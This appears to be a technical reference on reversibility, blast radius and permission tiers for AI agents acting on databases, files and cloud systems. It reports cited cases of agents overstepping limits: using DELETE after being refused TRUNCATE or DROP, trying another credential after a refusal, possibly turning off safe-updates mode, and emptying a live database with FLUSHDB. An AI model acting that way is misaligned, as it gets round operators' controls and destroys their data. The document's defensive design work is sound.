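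Committing early means that a rollback can no longer cancel the finished steps. For each step Ti, the programmer therefore writes a compensating transaction Ci. If the saga finishes, the database has run T1 to Tn. If the saga has to stop after step j, the database runs the compensations in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

In one of the paper's examples, a saga adds an airline reservation to a flight that already has 40, making 41. Four other customers then book, bringing the total to 45, before the saga has to stop. Resetting the count to 40 would erase those four unrelated bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one instead. This leaves 44 reservations and does not return the database to its earlier state.

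Other actions are harder to compensate for. According to Garcia-Molina and Salem, someone who has sent a letter can send a second one explaining the problem, and someone who has written a cheque can ask the bank to stop payment. Firing a missile may be impossible to compensate for. Labelling a tool "undo" or "refund" therefore doesn't prove that it can fully reverse an action. A second letter, for example, cannot stop the recipient from acting on the first. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi's class R2 requires that the cost be limited and that the person in charge accept any remaining difference.

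A compensation can also fail. If it contains a bug or needs a file that no longer exists, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can then neither finish nor cancel. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version in advance or calling a programmer to correct the code. They admit that manual repair is inelegant, but it is tolerable because a waiting saga holds no locks, so other users can carry on.

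Several recent systems apply sagas to AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) (2026)* has developers declare each action together with the action that undoes it. The system logs what the agent does and, if the task can no longer be completed, runs the matching undo for each step in reverse order, so the language model does not have to work out how to recover. SagaLLM, as described in *POLAR (2026)*, relies more on the model and generates the compensating actions while building the workflow. Declared pairs seem safer because a programmer can test them beforehand, but they cannot cover a tool whose supplier never declared one.

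*Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Restoring an agent's memory does not undo its actions outside that memory, and can make things worse. The survey describes an agent that restarts from a saved state after sending a payment. If the payment was sent after the save, the restored memory does not include it, and the agent may pay again.

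### Undoing an edit after somebody else has changed the file

The airline example suggests that restoring an old state can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying an agent's edit to four versions of a text file with different character sets and line endings. In some scenarios, a second edit followed, representing a colleague's work. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit: restoring the saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit, and a three-way merge. The merge uses the saved original to separate the agent's changes from later ones and tries to remove only the agent's.

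| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |

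All four files gave the same result in every cell. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. These count as successes under the planning definition because the file returned exactly to its original state. The remaining 12 of the 48 observations tested a failure to save a copy in advance, and in those the system withheld the agent's edit.

Both of the safer methods sometimes leave the agent's mistake in place until a person decides what to do. Automatic recovery may work on a file with little activity but stop on one that several people have been editing. The paper's classifier, the program that assigns the classes, supplies none of these methods. The researchers added them for the experiment, and anyone running an agent would have to do the same.

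Brown and Patterson's email tool preserves work done after a mistake by replaying users' requests. It saves copies of the server's data and logs what users ask the server to do, such as "delete this message". After a mistake, the operator rewinds the whole server, makes repairs and then replays the logged requests. The server redelivers mail that arrived after the mistake, this time correctly. The tool replays requests rather than stored results because stored results would bring back the damage that the operator had just repaired. This method needs a complete log of requests in a form that software can run again, and many of the systems that agents use, unlike email, do not have one.

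### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

Many tools come with a documented undo, but that doesn't prove their actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested the undo for six tools that agents use with Git, which records the history of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database system that keeps its data in a single file. They ran 16 scenarios in all, each with two sets of text, for 32 observations. A complete repeat gave the same results.

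A Git commit adds a snapshot of chosen changes to the project's history. A "soft reset" undoes a commit by moving the history back by one commit and leaving the files alone. This worked for an ordinary commit in both trials, which fits the tool's R1 label. It did not fully work when the commit completed a merge, an operation that joins two lines of work. The history and files returned to their earlier state, but the markers that indicate a merge is in progress were not restored. If somebody then commits the same files again, Git creates an ordinary commit, with no record that the two lines of work were joined.

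The soft reset caused a more serious error when another contributor had committed after the agent. Moving back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest, and stopping if it was not, prevented the error.

Git lets a programmer select some of a file's changes for the next commit and leave the rest for later. `git_reset` clears that selection but keeps the file's text, so the loss is less visible. The apparent undo is to add the file again, but that selects all its changes and doesn't restore a partial selection.

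In SQLite, the obvious way to undo the creation of a table is to drop it. This restored the original database when the table was plain and unused. When the table numbered its rows automatically, dropping it left behind an empty internal table. Most people would accept that leftover, which makes the action compensable. But if somebody had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row too. The database again matched its original state exactly, because that state had never included the row.

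The `write_query` tool, which runs SQL that changes data, committed its change before returning a result, so a later ROLLBACK had no open transaction to cancel.

The researchers could still reverse the change by saving the old value and using a conditional update. For Ana's row, the command would be:

`UPDATE customers SET city = 'Lisbon' WHERE id = 1 AND city = 'Leeds'`

This restores Lisbon only if the city is still the one that the agent wrote. In the experiments, the command restored the old value when nothing else had changed or when someone had edited a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the command matched no rows and left the newer value alone. Like the preconditions in Morak and colleagues' proof, the condition limits the undo to the state for which it was written. `write_query` has the R4 label because it accepts any SQL, including commands that can't be undone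 this way, but a call whose old value was saved may be much easier to reverse.

These are small experiments with artificial files and tables on local machines. The researchers chose scenarios that seemed likely to expose problems, so the results cannot show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. Two trials are still enough to disprove a claim that a soft reset always restores the earlier state. The successes call for more caution because later edits always arrived one at a time, and nobody changed a file while a recovery was running, which is when a check followed by a restore can go wrong. The experiments also did not test the third condition for restoration, since no outsiders were involved.

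### Closing a browser tab

Even closing a browser tab can destroy a long message that someone has typed but not sent. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in three browsers, using a web form with either a plain text box or a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold type. The page saved the draft in different ways, including "session storage", which normally lasts only as long as the tab, and "local storage", which remains after the tab closes. The table shows what came back when the researchers reopened the closed tab with the browser's own command.

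| What the page had saved | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, plain text box | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Full draft in session storage | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Full draft in local storage | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Only the first edit, in local storage | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Nothing, rich-text editor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

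Each result comes from two drafts, each tested twice. Safari ran as an ordinary desktop program, while the other two browsers ran under automated control without a visible window, so the difference may come from the test method as well as from the browser. But within a single browser, the same action had opposite results for a plain text box and a rich-text editor.

Opening the page's address afresh instead of reopening the tab restored the full draft only when the page had saved all of it in local storage. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also removed drafts that the reopen command would have recovered before the restart. An unsaved draft can therefore become unrecoverable when the computer installs an update and restarts, even if neither the agent nor the user touches it.

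The registry lists closing the browser as R3, and the paper's reviewer rated it R4, but neither label fits every case in the table. With full local storage, the agent may be able to restore everything, whereas the researchers could not recover an unsaved rich-text draft by any route they tried after closing the tab. The command and its arguments are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the page, the browser and what has happened since.

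Whether a call can be reversed therefore depends on the setting in which it is made, and a label on a tool's name can only describe the typical or worst case. Weber and colleagues offered two checks in their cloud tool. The offline check tests each operation in every situation the model allows, so it can reject an operation because of a situation that never arises. The online check tests only the current state, just before the operation runs. It is more exact but slower, because the tool first has to query the cloud. The offline check may be good enough for an agent that closes hundreds of tabs a day, but the online check is worth the delay before deleting a disk.

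An online check still depends on someone having correctly described how to reverse the action. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They would also want evidence that the recovery works and protects later edits, and that the call has no irreversible effects outside the system.

### How reliable the class labels are

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance. They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that have some effect as R4. This figure is a count of tools rather than calls, and a tool's basic label reflects the broadest effect it could have, so the high share does not mean that most changes made by agents are irreversible. For example, `write_query` is labelled R4 even though many of its calls change a single value that somebody could have saved.

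The authors also ran 738 checks of the classifier, and it gave the expected class every time. They derived the expected classes from the classifier's own rules, so the checks confirm that the program applies those rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

A human review gives a better idea of where the labels are weak, though it was far from independent. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of information. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong, rating a browser search tool as having no effect even though it has an option to write the results to a file.

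Even with that help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Of the other 73, the reviewer rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the registry did and six as easier. The two agreed on 30 of the 34 tools labelled irreversible, but on only one of the 31 labelled restorable. The reviewer rated 15 of the other restorable tools R2, ten R3 and five R4. Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change, which are two of the three conditions that define R1. Under the suggested rules, R1 is the only class in which an agent can change something without approval, either for the single call or through a budget set in advance, so a wrong R1 label has the most direct consequences. Before relying on an R1 label, whoever runs the agent would do well to test the undo on a copy of the real system, with another edit made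 after the change being undone.

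## Blast radius: how much one call can reach

An undo that works for one deleted row may not work for a whole deleted table, so whoever runs an agent also needs to know how much a call could affect. Blast radius is an upper limit on that amount. The damage a call actually does, and the damage to expect on average, may be smaller.

Suppose an agent must delete three test orders from the shop's table of 1,000,000, and it omits the WHERE condition once in 10,000 attempts. Almost every attempt does no damage, but an attempt without the condition deletes every order, so the expected loss is about 100 orders per attempt (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). Until the agent has written its command, the blast radius is at least the whole table.

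Calculating an expected loss requires an error rate, which few operators know. They can calculate an upper limit on the loss without it, but that limit gives far-fetched mistakes the same weight as common ones.

### The term in cloud operations

Engineers who ran large online services used the term "blast radius" before AI agents were common. Some practise chaos engineering, deliberately causing small failures in a live system to find its weaknesses. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* describes experiments that were meant to affect a small percentage of users but spread further through cascading failures, so the engineers had to stop them. They had underestimated the blast radius because they didn't know everything that depended on the part they broke.

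AWS, Amazon's cloud division, limits the blast radius of a backup power fault by putting a small backup unit in every rack of servers. It would otherwise need large units that fill a room of their own, and a fault there would affect far more equipment. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post, reports a talk in which Peter DeSantis of Amazon explained this choice.

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) recommends a similar approach for software, comparing it to a ship's watertight compartments. A company runs several separate copies of its service, called cells, and each handles some of the customers. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one cell fails, 90 requests are unaffected. Cells offer less protection against an agent whose credential works in all ten, because it can delete data in every cell.

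The blog post defines blast radius as the extent of an incident's impact, which is known only afterwards. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) defines it as "the maximum impact that might be sustained", which someone can estimate before allowing a call. *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) also counts fast recovery as a way to reduce blast radius. For grading an agent's calls, it seems better to count recovery under irreversibility, because otherwise a large deletion with a quick undo could get the same score as a small permanent one.

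### What sets the limit

A call's arguments are the most visible factor in its blast radius. AWS's *TerminateInstances* describes a command that permanently deletes rented servers. One call can name from one to 1,000 servers. By default it also deletes the disks that were attached when each server started, even though the caller never lists them.

The credential determines which arguments can succeed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes methods that use a map of permissions to count every resource an account can reach. The count is an upper limit on how much the agent could reach through all its uses of the account, so it may be far too high for one call.

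*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a budget. Its definition covers agents that delegate work to other agents, and for an agent p it reads:

BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

R(S(p)) is the set of resources within the agent's permitted scope. Whoever runs the system gives each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The agent has a ceiling, β_max, and has already used β_consumed of it. With a ceiling of 0.5 and 0.2 used, it can still touch a scratch table scored 0.1 but not a customer table scored 0.6. A helper agent inherits the used budget and gets no wider scope than the agent that called it, so its blast radius can't be larger than the caller's. These limits depend on accurate scores, so if someone scores a table at 0.1 because they forgot that the shop's website reads it, the budget doesn't protect the website.

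Objects that depend on the target can also increase how much one call can reach. An administrator can set a foreign key to delete an order's lines along with the order, so a command that names three orders may remove a dozen rows. CASCADE can extend TRUNCATE and DROP in similar ways. A call may disrupt live services even when it deletes no further data, since customers can't check out if the website can't find the orders table.

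Finally, blast radius depends on where the backups are. If a backup sits in the same database as the original and the agent's credential can delete it, one call may destroy both. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested agents on several database systems. Under the default setup, only a backup copy of this kind was lost in more than half of the trials with a loss. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that blast radius follows from what an agent can do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities.

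### Why the command's name is not enough

A DELETE without a WHERE clause empties a table just as TRUNCATE does. A DROP does almost no harm if the table is empty and was just created for a test. Ranking calls by command name, with DROP as the most severe, would put that DROP above a DELETE that removes a million orders.

Blocking one command also leaves the others available. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, some agents whose accounts could not run TRUNCATE used DELETE instead. Partly for this reason, restricting accounts barely changed how many original rows were lost on PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems. Restrictions worked better on Valkey, which keeps data in memory, and Kafka, which stores streams of messages. On those systems, withholding the bulk-deletion commands removed the destructive operation altogether and prevented the loss of original data.

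These results favour rating each call with its arguments over rating each tool once. *Do I Need the Cloud?*, published in October 2026, does this for a system in which a small local model proposes each step and hands difficult steps to a larger model. The system demands more confidence from the small model before it may carry out a risky call itself. The paper's four tiers, R0 to R3, are its own and differ from Waghmare and Sufi's recovery classes:

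| Tier | Kind of call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads | Search a calendar |
| R1 | Reversible change with low impact | Draft an email without sending it |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Send an email to an outsider |
| R3 | Destructive or difficult to reverse | Permanently delete a file |

The paper's claim that a filter can lower the tier of a bulk delete doesn't fit well with its own examples. The paper puts a filtered bulk deletion of emails in R3, the top tier, so an unfiltered one can't rank higher. The two would differ only if a narrow enough filter lowered the filtered one to R2, and the description of R2 doesn't really fit a deletion.

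The paper calls its tiers a research annotation, not a security standard, and its experiments don't show that the tiers prevent destructive mistakes. With the same share of steps handed to the larger model, the system made wrong calls rated R2 or above in 3.8% of steps when it used risk information and 5.8% when it didn't, a difference of one step out of 52. The test contained no R3 calls. A second test with longer tasks did, but the paper doesn't report its results by tier.

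Most products set permissions more coarsely than this. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that many agents, including Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, allow or deny a whole tool. The finest rules it found, in Google's Gemini CLI and a product called Intercept, could treat different values of an argument differently.

*RATION* (2026) derives such rules from the user's request. A model looks for restrictions on which values an argument may take, the largest number allowed in one call, and the total across calls. It must not invent restrictions that the user didn't state. "Refund at most €50" therefore produces a limit, but "clean up the test orders" produces no limit on the number of orders.

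Rules about arguments work well for a refund tool, where the amount is a number the host can check. For `execute_sql`, the argument is a line of SQL that doesn't include the number of rows it will delete, so someone has to estimate that number from the data.

### Estimating the limit before a call

The simplest way to check how many rows a DELETE will remove is to first run a count with the same condition. If `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'` returns 3, the DELETE should remove three orders. But if an import mistakenly marks 5,000 real orders as tests between the count and the DELETE, the DELETE removes 5,003. A safer method is to run the DELETE inside a transaction, compare the number of deleted rows with the count, and roll back if they differ. Neither number includes the order lines that a cascading foreign key deletes along with the orders.

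Databases can also show how they would run a command, using EXPLAIN. In PostgreSQL, plain EXPLAIN gives an estimate without running the command, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs it, so an agent that used it to preview a DELETE would delete the rows. PostgreSQL's documentation advises putting it between BEGIN and ROLLBACK so that the changes are undone.

A function can hide a deletion from all these checks. `SELECT tidy_orders()` looks like a read, but the function may contain a DELETE, and it may run with its author's permissions instead of the agent's. A host that allows every SELECT would allow this call.

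A dry run processes a request without carrying it out, but dry runs vary widely in how much they test. The `DryRun` option of TerminateInstances checks only whether the caller has permission, so an account allowed to delete any server gets the same answer for one test machine as for a thousand live ones.

Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, does more in a dry run. The version announced in Kubernetes (2019) puts the request through the normal checks and returns the resulting object without saving it. Companies can add their own checking programs, and Kubernetes refuses the dry run unless they all declare that they have no side effects. Knative, whose software runs on Kubernetes, notes that during a dry run nothing contacts outside systems and the controllers, the programs that carry out the work after Kubernetes accepts a request, don't act. A dry run can therefore miss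 whatever the controllers would have deleted.

Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from written descriptions, can list every object it would create, change or destroy. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the final effect may differ if somebody changes the system after the preview. A user can save the plan to a file and apply that exact plan, so the agent can't substitute a different one after approval.

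PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking* suggests running DROP without CASCADE to find out what depends on a table. If any objects do, PostgreSQL rejects the command and names them. This test is risky for an agent because the DROP succeeds if nothing depends on the table. Running it inside a transaction that always ends in a rollback keeps the table from being lost.

The list can also be incomplete. In PostgreSQL's example, a function reads a table called `my_colors`, but PostgreSQL doesn't check the function's code for dependencies because it is stored as plain text. PostgreSQL drops the table without mentioning the function, which fails the next time somebody uses it. If the programmer had written the function in the newer SQL-standard style, PostgreSQL would have recorded the dependency. Programs outside the database, such as the shop's website, never appear in the list.

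An AWS policy states which actions an account may take, on which resources, and under what conditions. The resources can be everything the company has or only the ones the policy names, so reading the policy gives an upper limit on the blast radius even when nobody knows what the agent will try. The actual reach may be greater if the account can change its own limits or the agent finds another credential. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* warns that an agent refused under one account may try another. Operators should therefore disable default administrator passwords and keep every other credential out of the agent's reach.

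### Making the limit smaller

MySQL accepts a row limit on a deletion. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test' LIMIT 3` removes at most three orders, even if 5,003 match. But MySQL's *Replication and LIMIT* explains that the order of the affected rows is undefined without an ORDER BY, so the command could delete any three of the matching orders. An agent could still remove all of them by repeating the command.

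MySQL's command-line program also has a safe-updates mode, switched on with `--safe-updates` or `--i-am-a-dummy`. According to MySQL, it rejects an UPDATE or DELETE unless the command has a LIMIT or identifies rows by a key in the WHERE clause. This stops the common mistake of leaving out the condition. The mode also sets a limit of 1,000 rows, but only for the results of a SELECT, so `DELETE FROM orders LIMIT 1000000` passes the check and empties the shop's table.

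Safe-updates mode doesn't cover TRUNCATE or DROP. It is also set per connection, so an agent that can run arbitrary SQL can turn it off. Sometimes it blocks a harmless command. If `c1` is an indexed text column and the agent writes `WHERE c1 = 2222` without quotation marks, MySQL may be unable to use the index and will then reject the command, even though it names a key. An agent might respond by turning the mode off, which would be worse than having the command rejected.

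Deletion protection marks an object so that an ordinary delete request fails. AWS offers this for servers, but a request that it reports as failed can still delete some of them. In AWS's example, one call asks to delete servers A and B in one data-centre zone and C and D in another, and only C is protected. AWS deletes A and B, keeps C and D, and reports that the request failed. An agent could wrongly conclude from that report that all four servers still exist. An account with the right to change a server's settings can also turn the protection off with one AWS command, so the agent's credential shouldn't include that right.

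A narrow credential is a stronger control because it doesn't depend on how the agent words its command. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* recommends giving agents the least-privileged account that the database's vendor describes. It treats a list of forbidden commands only as a supplement, since people have published ways around such lists. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes several layers around the agent, including restrictions on files, networks and spending. Each layer may also remove something the agent needs, so the aim is the tightest set of restrictions that still lets it do its job.

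Backups need a separate credential that the agent can't obtain. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), only backups in protected storage survived attacks that also destroyed the agent's own copies. Storing a backup on another machine isn't enough if the agent's account can delete it there.

### One deletion under two credentials

Suppose the shop moves its test orders into their own table. Its PostgreSQL database now has a schema named `shop` with five tables: 1,000,000 orders, 3,000,000 order lines, a backup copy of the 1,000,000 orders, 200 test orders, and 600 test order lines (three for each test order). Deleting a test order also deletes its lines, through a foreign key. The agent's job is to remove test orders 17, 18 and 19.

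The broad credential owns the schema and everything in it. The narrow one can only read and delete rows in `test_orders`, and cannot call functions that could do more. The table gives the largest number of rows one SQL command could remove.

| What is known about the command | Broad credential | Narrow credential |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5,000,800 | 800 |
| `DELETE FROM test_orders WHERE id IN (17, 18, 19)` | 12 | 12 |
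| `DELETE FROM test_orders` | 800 | 800 |
| `TRUNCATE orders CASCADE` | 4,000,000 | 0 (refused) |
| `DROP SCHEMA shop CASCADE` | 5,000,800 | 0 (refused) |

Before the agent writes its command, the limit on what it could destroy is more than 6,000 times higher with the broad credential than with the narrow one. The correct DELETE removes three test orders and their nine lines under either credential. A host that reads each command could let this one run under the broad credential, but it would have to recognise every dangerous command. With the narrow credential, a command the host misjudges can destroy at most 800 rows.

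The narrow credential's limit is 800 because the foreign key also deletes order lines, even though the agent has no rights on their table. Someone who read only the list of permissions would put the limit at 200.

If the shop has to keep the broad credential for another job, it can at least move the backup to an account that the agent can't use. The limit falls only from 5,000,800 to 4,000,800 rows, but the shop could then recover its orders from the copy after the worst command in the table. The row count doesn't reflect most of this benefit because it weights the backup the same as any other million rows.

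## Turning the three commands into permission tiers

A narrow credential limits what an agent can destroy, but some agents need to delete things that matter, and whoever runs them has to decide which deletions need approval. Deciding this by SQL command relies on four premises:

1. The kind of command shows its scope: some items, all the items, or the container that holds them.
2. A wider scope goes with a harder recovery.
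3. The host can establish both before the call runs.
4. Asking a person about the higher-ranked calls improves the outcome.

If all four premises held, the host could read the command, look up its rank and apply a rule. The fourth premise is about how people respond to prompts, so testing it requires measurements of confirmation gates. The behaviour of real databases is enough to test the other three.

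### Whether the command shows the scope

*Supabase MCP Server*, a community-built server for the database platform Supabase, comes close to the proposal. It always allows SELECT. DELETE requires the user to switch on an "unsafe mode" first. DROP and TRUNCATE require both that mode and explicit confirmation, and the server never allows a whole project to be deleted. It identifies commands with PostgreSQL's own parser, so unusual spacing is unlikely to cause a misclassification. But once unsafe mode is on, `DELETE FROM orders` can remove a million orders without confirmation, while truncating an empty scratch table requires it.

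Simpler rules match words in the query text. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan against formal rules, bars any query containing "DROP TABLE", "DROP DATABASE" or "TRUNCATE". A query containing "DELETE" must also contain "WHERE". As written, these rules would allow `DROP SCHEMA shop CASCADE`, which removes every table in the `shop` schema. They would also block a harmless search for support tickets with "TRUNCATE" in the title.

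TRUNCATE can affect several tables or only part of one. In PostgreSQL, CASCADE can extend it to other tables. Microsoft explains that in SQL Server, a user can limit it to chosen partitions, the sections into which an administrator has divided a large table. If the orders are partitioned by month, one TRUNCATE can remove February's orders and leave the rest.

From the command's name alone, the host can therefore reliably tell only whether the table will survive. DROP TABLE removes it, while TRUNCATE and DELETE leave it in place. To find out how much data will be deleted, the host also needs the command's condition and options, and often the data itself.

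### Whether wider scope means harder recovery

In the five systems compared earlier, commands with wider scope are at least as hard to undo as narrower ones before a transaction commits. After the commit, this is often no longer true. In Oracle, for example, a dropped table is often easier to recover than a truncated one.

Apache Cassandra, a database that spreads data over many machines, nearly reverses the ranking. By default it saves a snapshot before every TRUNCATE and DROP, but not before a row deletion or an update. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, agents running on small language models removed or altered protected rows in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials with default settings. The snapshots recovered the rows in all 62. With restricted accounts, one loss caused by an UPDATE remained after recovery.

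ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, lets users undo a DROP for 480 seconds by default, unless the command included the SYNC option. It has no such undo for TRUNCATE or row deletions.

The same researchers ran a scripted set of mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, and found the three commands equally recoverable. Without a backup, none of the four systems could undo a committed deletion, truncation or drop. With the minimum backup that each vendor describes, every protected row was recovered. The conditions were favourable, since the backup was fresh and nobody else had changed the data after it was made. Even so, the tests show that the backup can matter much more than the command.

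The widest command sometimes has the best undo, perhaps because setting aside a whole table's files for a few minutes is simpler than tracking every row that somebody might want back. Database designers also have the most reason to protect users from the largest mistakes. The command alone doesn't determine whether an action is irreversible. *AskDB* (2025), an agent that answers questions about databases in ordinary language, asks for a second confirmation before commands like TRUNCATE or DROP to warn the user that they are irreversible, but both can be undone on Cassandra's default settings.

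### What the host can know before the call

Some of the missing information lies outside the command. In the in-memory database Valkey, FLUSHDB empties whichever numbered database the connection is using. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, every connection started in database 0, which held the live data, and the agent's instructions placed the test data in database 1. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clean up the test data sent FLUSHDB without switching to database 1 and emptied the live database. The command's text would have been the same after switching, so a host could tell the two cases apart only by tracking which database the connection was using.

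Whether anyone can recover the data depends on precautions such as backups and snapshot settings, which aren't visible in the command. An operator can check these in advance and record the result for each database. The check needs repeating because somebody could later switch off the backups.

Recovery also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. If an agent drops a ClickHouse table at two in the morning and the first employee arrives at eight, the 480-second recovery window will have closed almost six hours earlier. Classifying the DROP as restorable would be right only if a person or program had been watching. It is safer to compare the recovery window with the longest time a mistake could plausibly go unnoticed, and to ignore any undo that expires sooner.

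When information is missing, the host needs a default, such as Waghmare and Sufi's R4. The system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asks the user when no rule matches, or when its classifier returns an invalid or low-confidence answer. Asking keeps the agent usable, but the user then has to decide without the information the classifier lacked.

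So the host can often establish both scope and recoverability beforehand, but rarely from the command alone.

### Three questions to put to a tool call

The SQL commands differ in ways that are useful for classifying other tools' actions. Three questions cover these differences separately, since they may not always occur together.

A call's scope level is S1 if it removes chosen items, S2 if it removes all the contents, and S3 if it removes the container. The level depends on the call's effect, so `DELETE FROM orders` is S2 because it removes every row, although most DELETE commands are S1. A folder is both an item in its parent folder and a container for its own files, so the cautious choice is S3 whenever the thing removed holds other things. After an S3 call, somebody may have to rebuild permissions, settings and links as well as contents.

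The levels don't measure how much data an action affects. Deleting 900,000 of a million orders is S1, while dropping an empty table is S3. An operator still needs to estimate the blast radius, and can use that estimate to make a rule stricter.

**Does the call leave a record of each item, so that you can repair items individually?** A DELETE can leave one through an audit trigger, which a TRUNCATE skips. Because of this difference, SQL Server blocks TRUNCATE on "system-versioned" tables, which keep earlier versions of their rows, and Microsoft tells users to run DELETE instead.

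A useful record has to contain the deleted item. Supabase MCP Server automatically saves a script of each command that changes the database, but the script `DROP TABLE orders` doesn't include the rows that were in the table. In an online shop, *Soteria* requires an agent to fetch a product's details before deleting that product. The rule probably exists to make the agent check its target, but it also puts a copy of the details in the agent's log, and somebody could use that copy to re-create the product. If the details leave out the photographs or customer reviews, those are still lost.

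**Does the call need a separate right?** PostgreSQL's *Privileges* describes separate privileges that let an administrator allow an agent to delete rows but withhold TRUNCATE and DROP. The database itself enforces this block, so it works even if the host misreads the SQL.

That protection is limited because the agent can still use DELETE. In one task in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the agent had to free disk space. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, it was refused a TRUNCATE or DROP and then used DELETE to remove rows from the same table.

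The scripted mistakes show the same limit. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, restricted accounts prevented all 12 losses from dropped objects, but only 3 of 12 from mass deletions and none of 6 from mass updates. This is because the accounts could not change the database's structure but could delete and update rows.

Other systems group these permissions differently. In Cassandra, one permission covers inserting, updating, deleting and truncating. In Kafka, deleting some messages and deleting a whole topic (a named stream of messages) require the same permission, so an agent that is allowed to delete messages can also delete the topic unless something in front of Kafka blocks the request.

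If a call has its own right, an operator can block it by withholding that right. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on the host to recognise the call. Having a separate right doesn't make a call more or less dangerous.

### A table of rules

The table below crosses the three scope levels with Waghmare and Sufi's five recovery classes. It is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has tested whether using it reduces harm.

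| | R0, no effect | R1, restorable | R2, compensable | R3, hard to recover | R4, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1, chosen items** | Run | Run and notify | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| **S2, all contents** | Run | Run and notify | Ask | Ask | Refuse |
| **S3, the container** | Run | Ask | Ask | Ask | Refuse |

Few real deletions are R0. The R0 column covers previews and files in a temporary workspace that only the agent uses. "Refuse" means the agent can't run the call even if somebody approves it during the task. A person who wants it done has to run it from their own account.

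The rule for a restorable call is stricter at S3 because everything that refers to the container fails until somebody restores it. Even a one-minute absence could stop a shop from taking orders. In the R4 column, the agent may ask to remove chosen items because permanently deleting a file is an ordinary part of tidying up. Refusing S2 and S3 calls there prevents one careless approval from permanently destroying a whole collection.

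The rule in this table depends mostly on the recovery class. It changes two or three times across each row, but changes down a column only under R1 and R4. Another author might draw the lines differently, but a table that let scope override recovery would repeat the error in the second premise.

Fifteen cells may be more than some operators can maintain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* also classifies actions by reversibility and impact, and it warns that a coarse grid blocks safe actions while a very fine one makes the classifier a burden to maintain. An operator could merge R2 and R3 here without changing any rule, as long as nobody had approved a budget for compensable actions.

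### Why the worst effect should decide

A single call can have several effects, and averaging their scores can hide the worst one. Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that moves 99 temporary files to the trash and permanently deletes one signed contract. If the host scored each effect from 0 to 4 by recovery class and took the average, the script would score (99 × 1 + 4) ÷ 100 = 1.03. That rounds to R1, so the script would run without approval. Adding more harmless files would lower the score further, even though the contract would still be gone. Averaging also treats R4 as twice as bad as R2, which nothing about the classes implies.

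A better method is to look up the rule for each effect and apply the strictest. If a call has effects e₁ to eₙ, then

rule(call) = max over i of rule(S(eᵢ), R(eᵢ))

where run < run and notify < ask < refuse. The script then needs approval because of the contract.

The order of these steps matters because combining the ratings first can make the result too strict. Suppose another call drops a restorable test table (S3, R1) and permanently deletes one temporary file (S1, R4). Each effect gets "ask", so the call gets "ask". Taking the highest scope and the highest recovery class separately would rate the call S3, R4 and give it "refuse", although neither effect alone warrants that.

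Several published systems besides Waghmare and Sufi's follow the same principle. The one in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* applies the most restrictive matching rule. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that gives each kind of effect, such as writing files or pushing to Git, a fixed level of reversibility. A tool gets the level of its least reversible effect. The tool's author may declare it less reversible than that, but the system refuses to start if any tool is declared more reversible.

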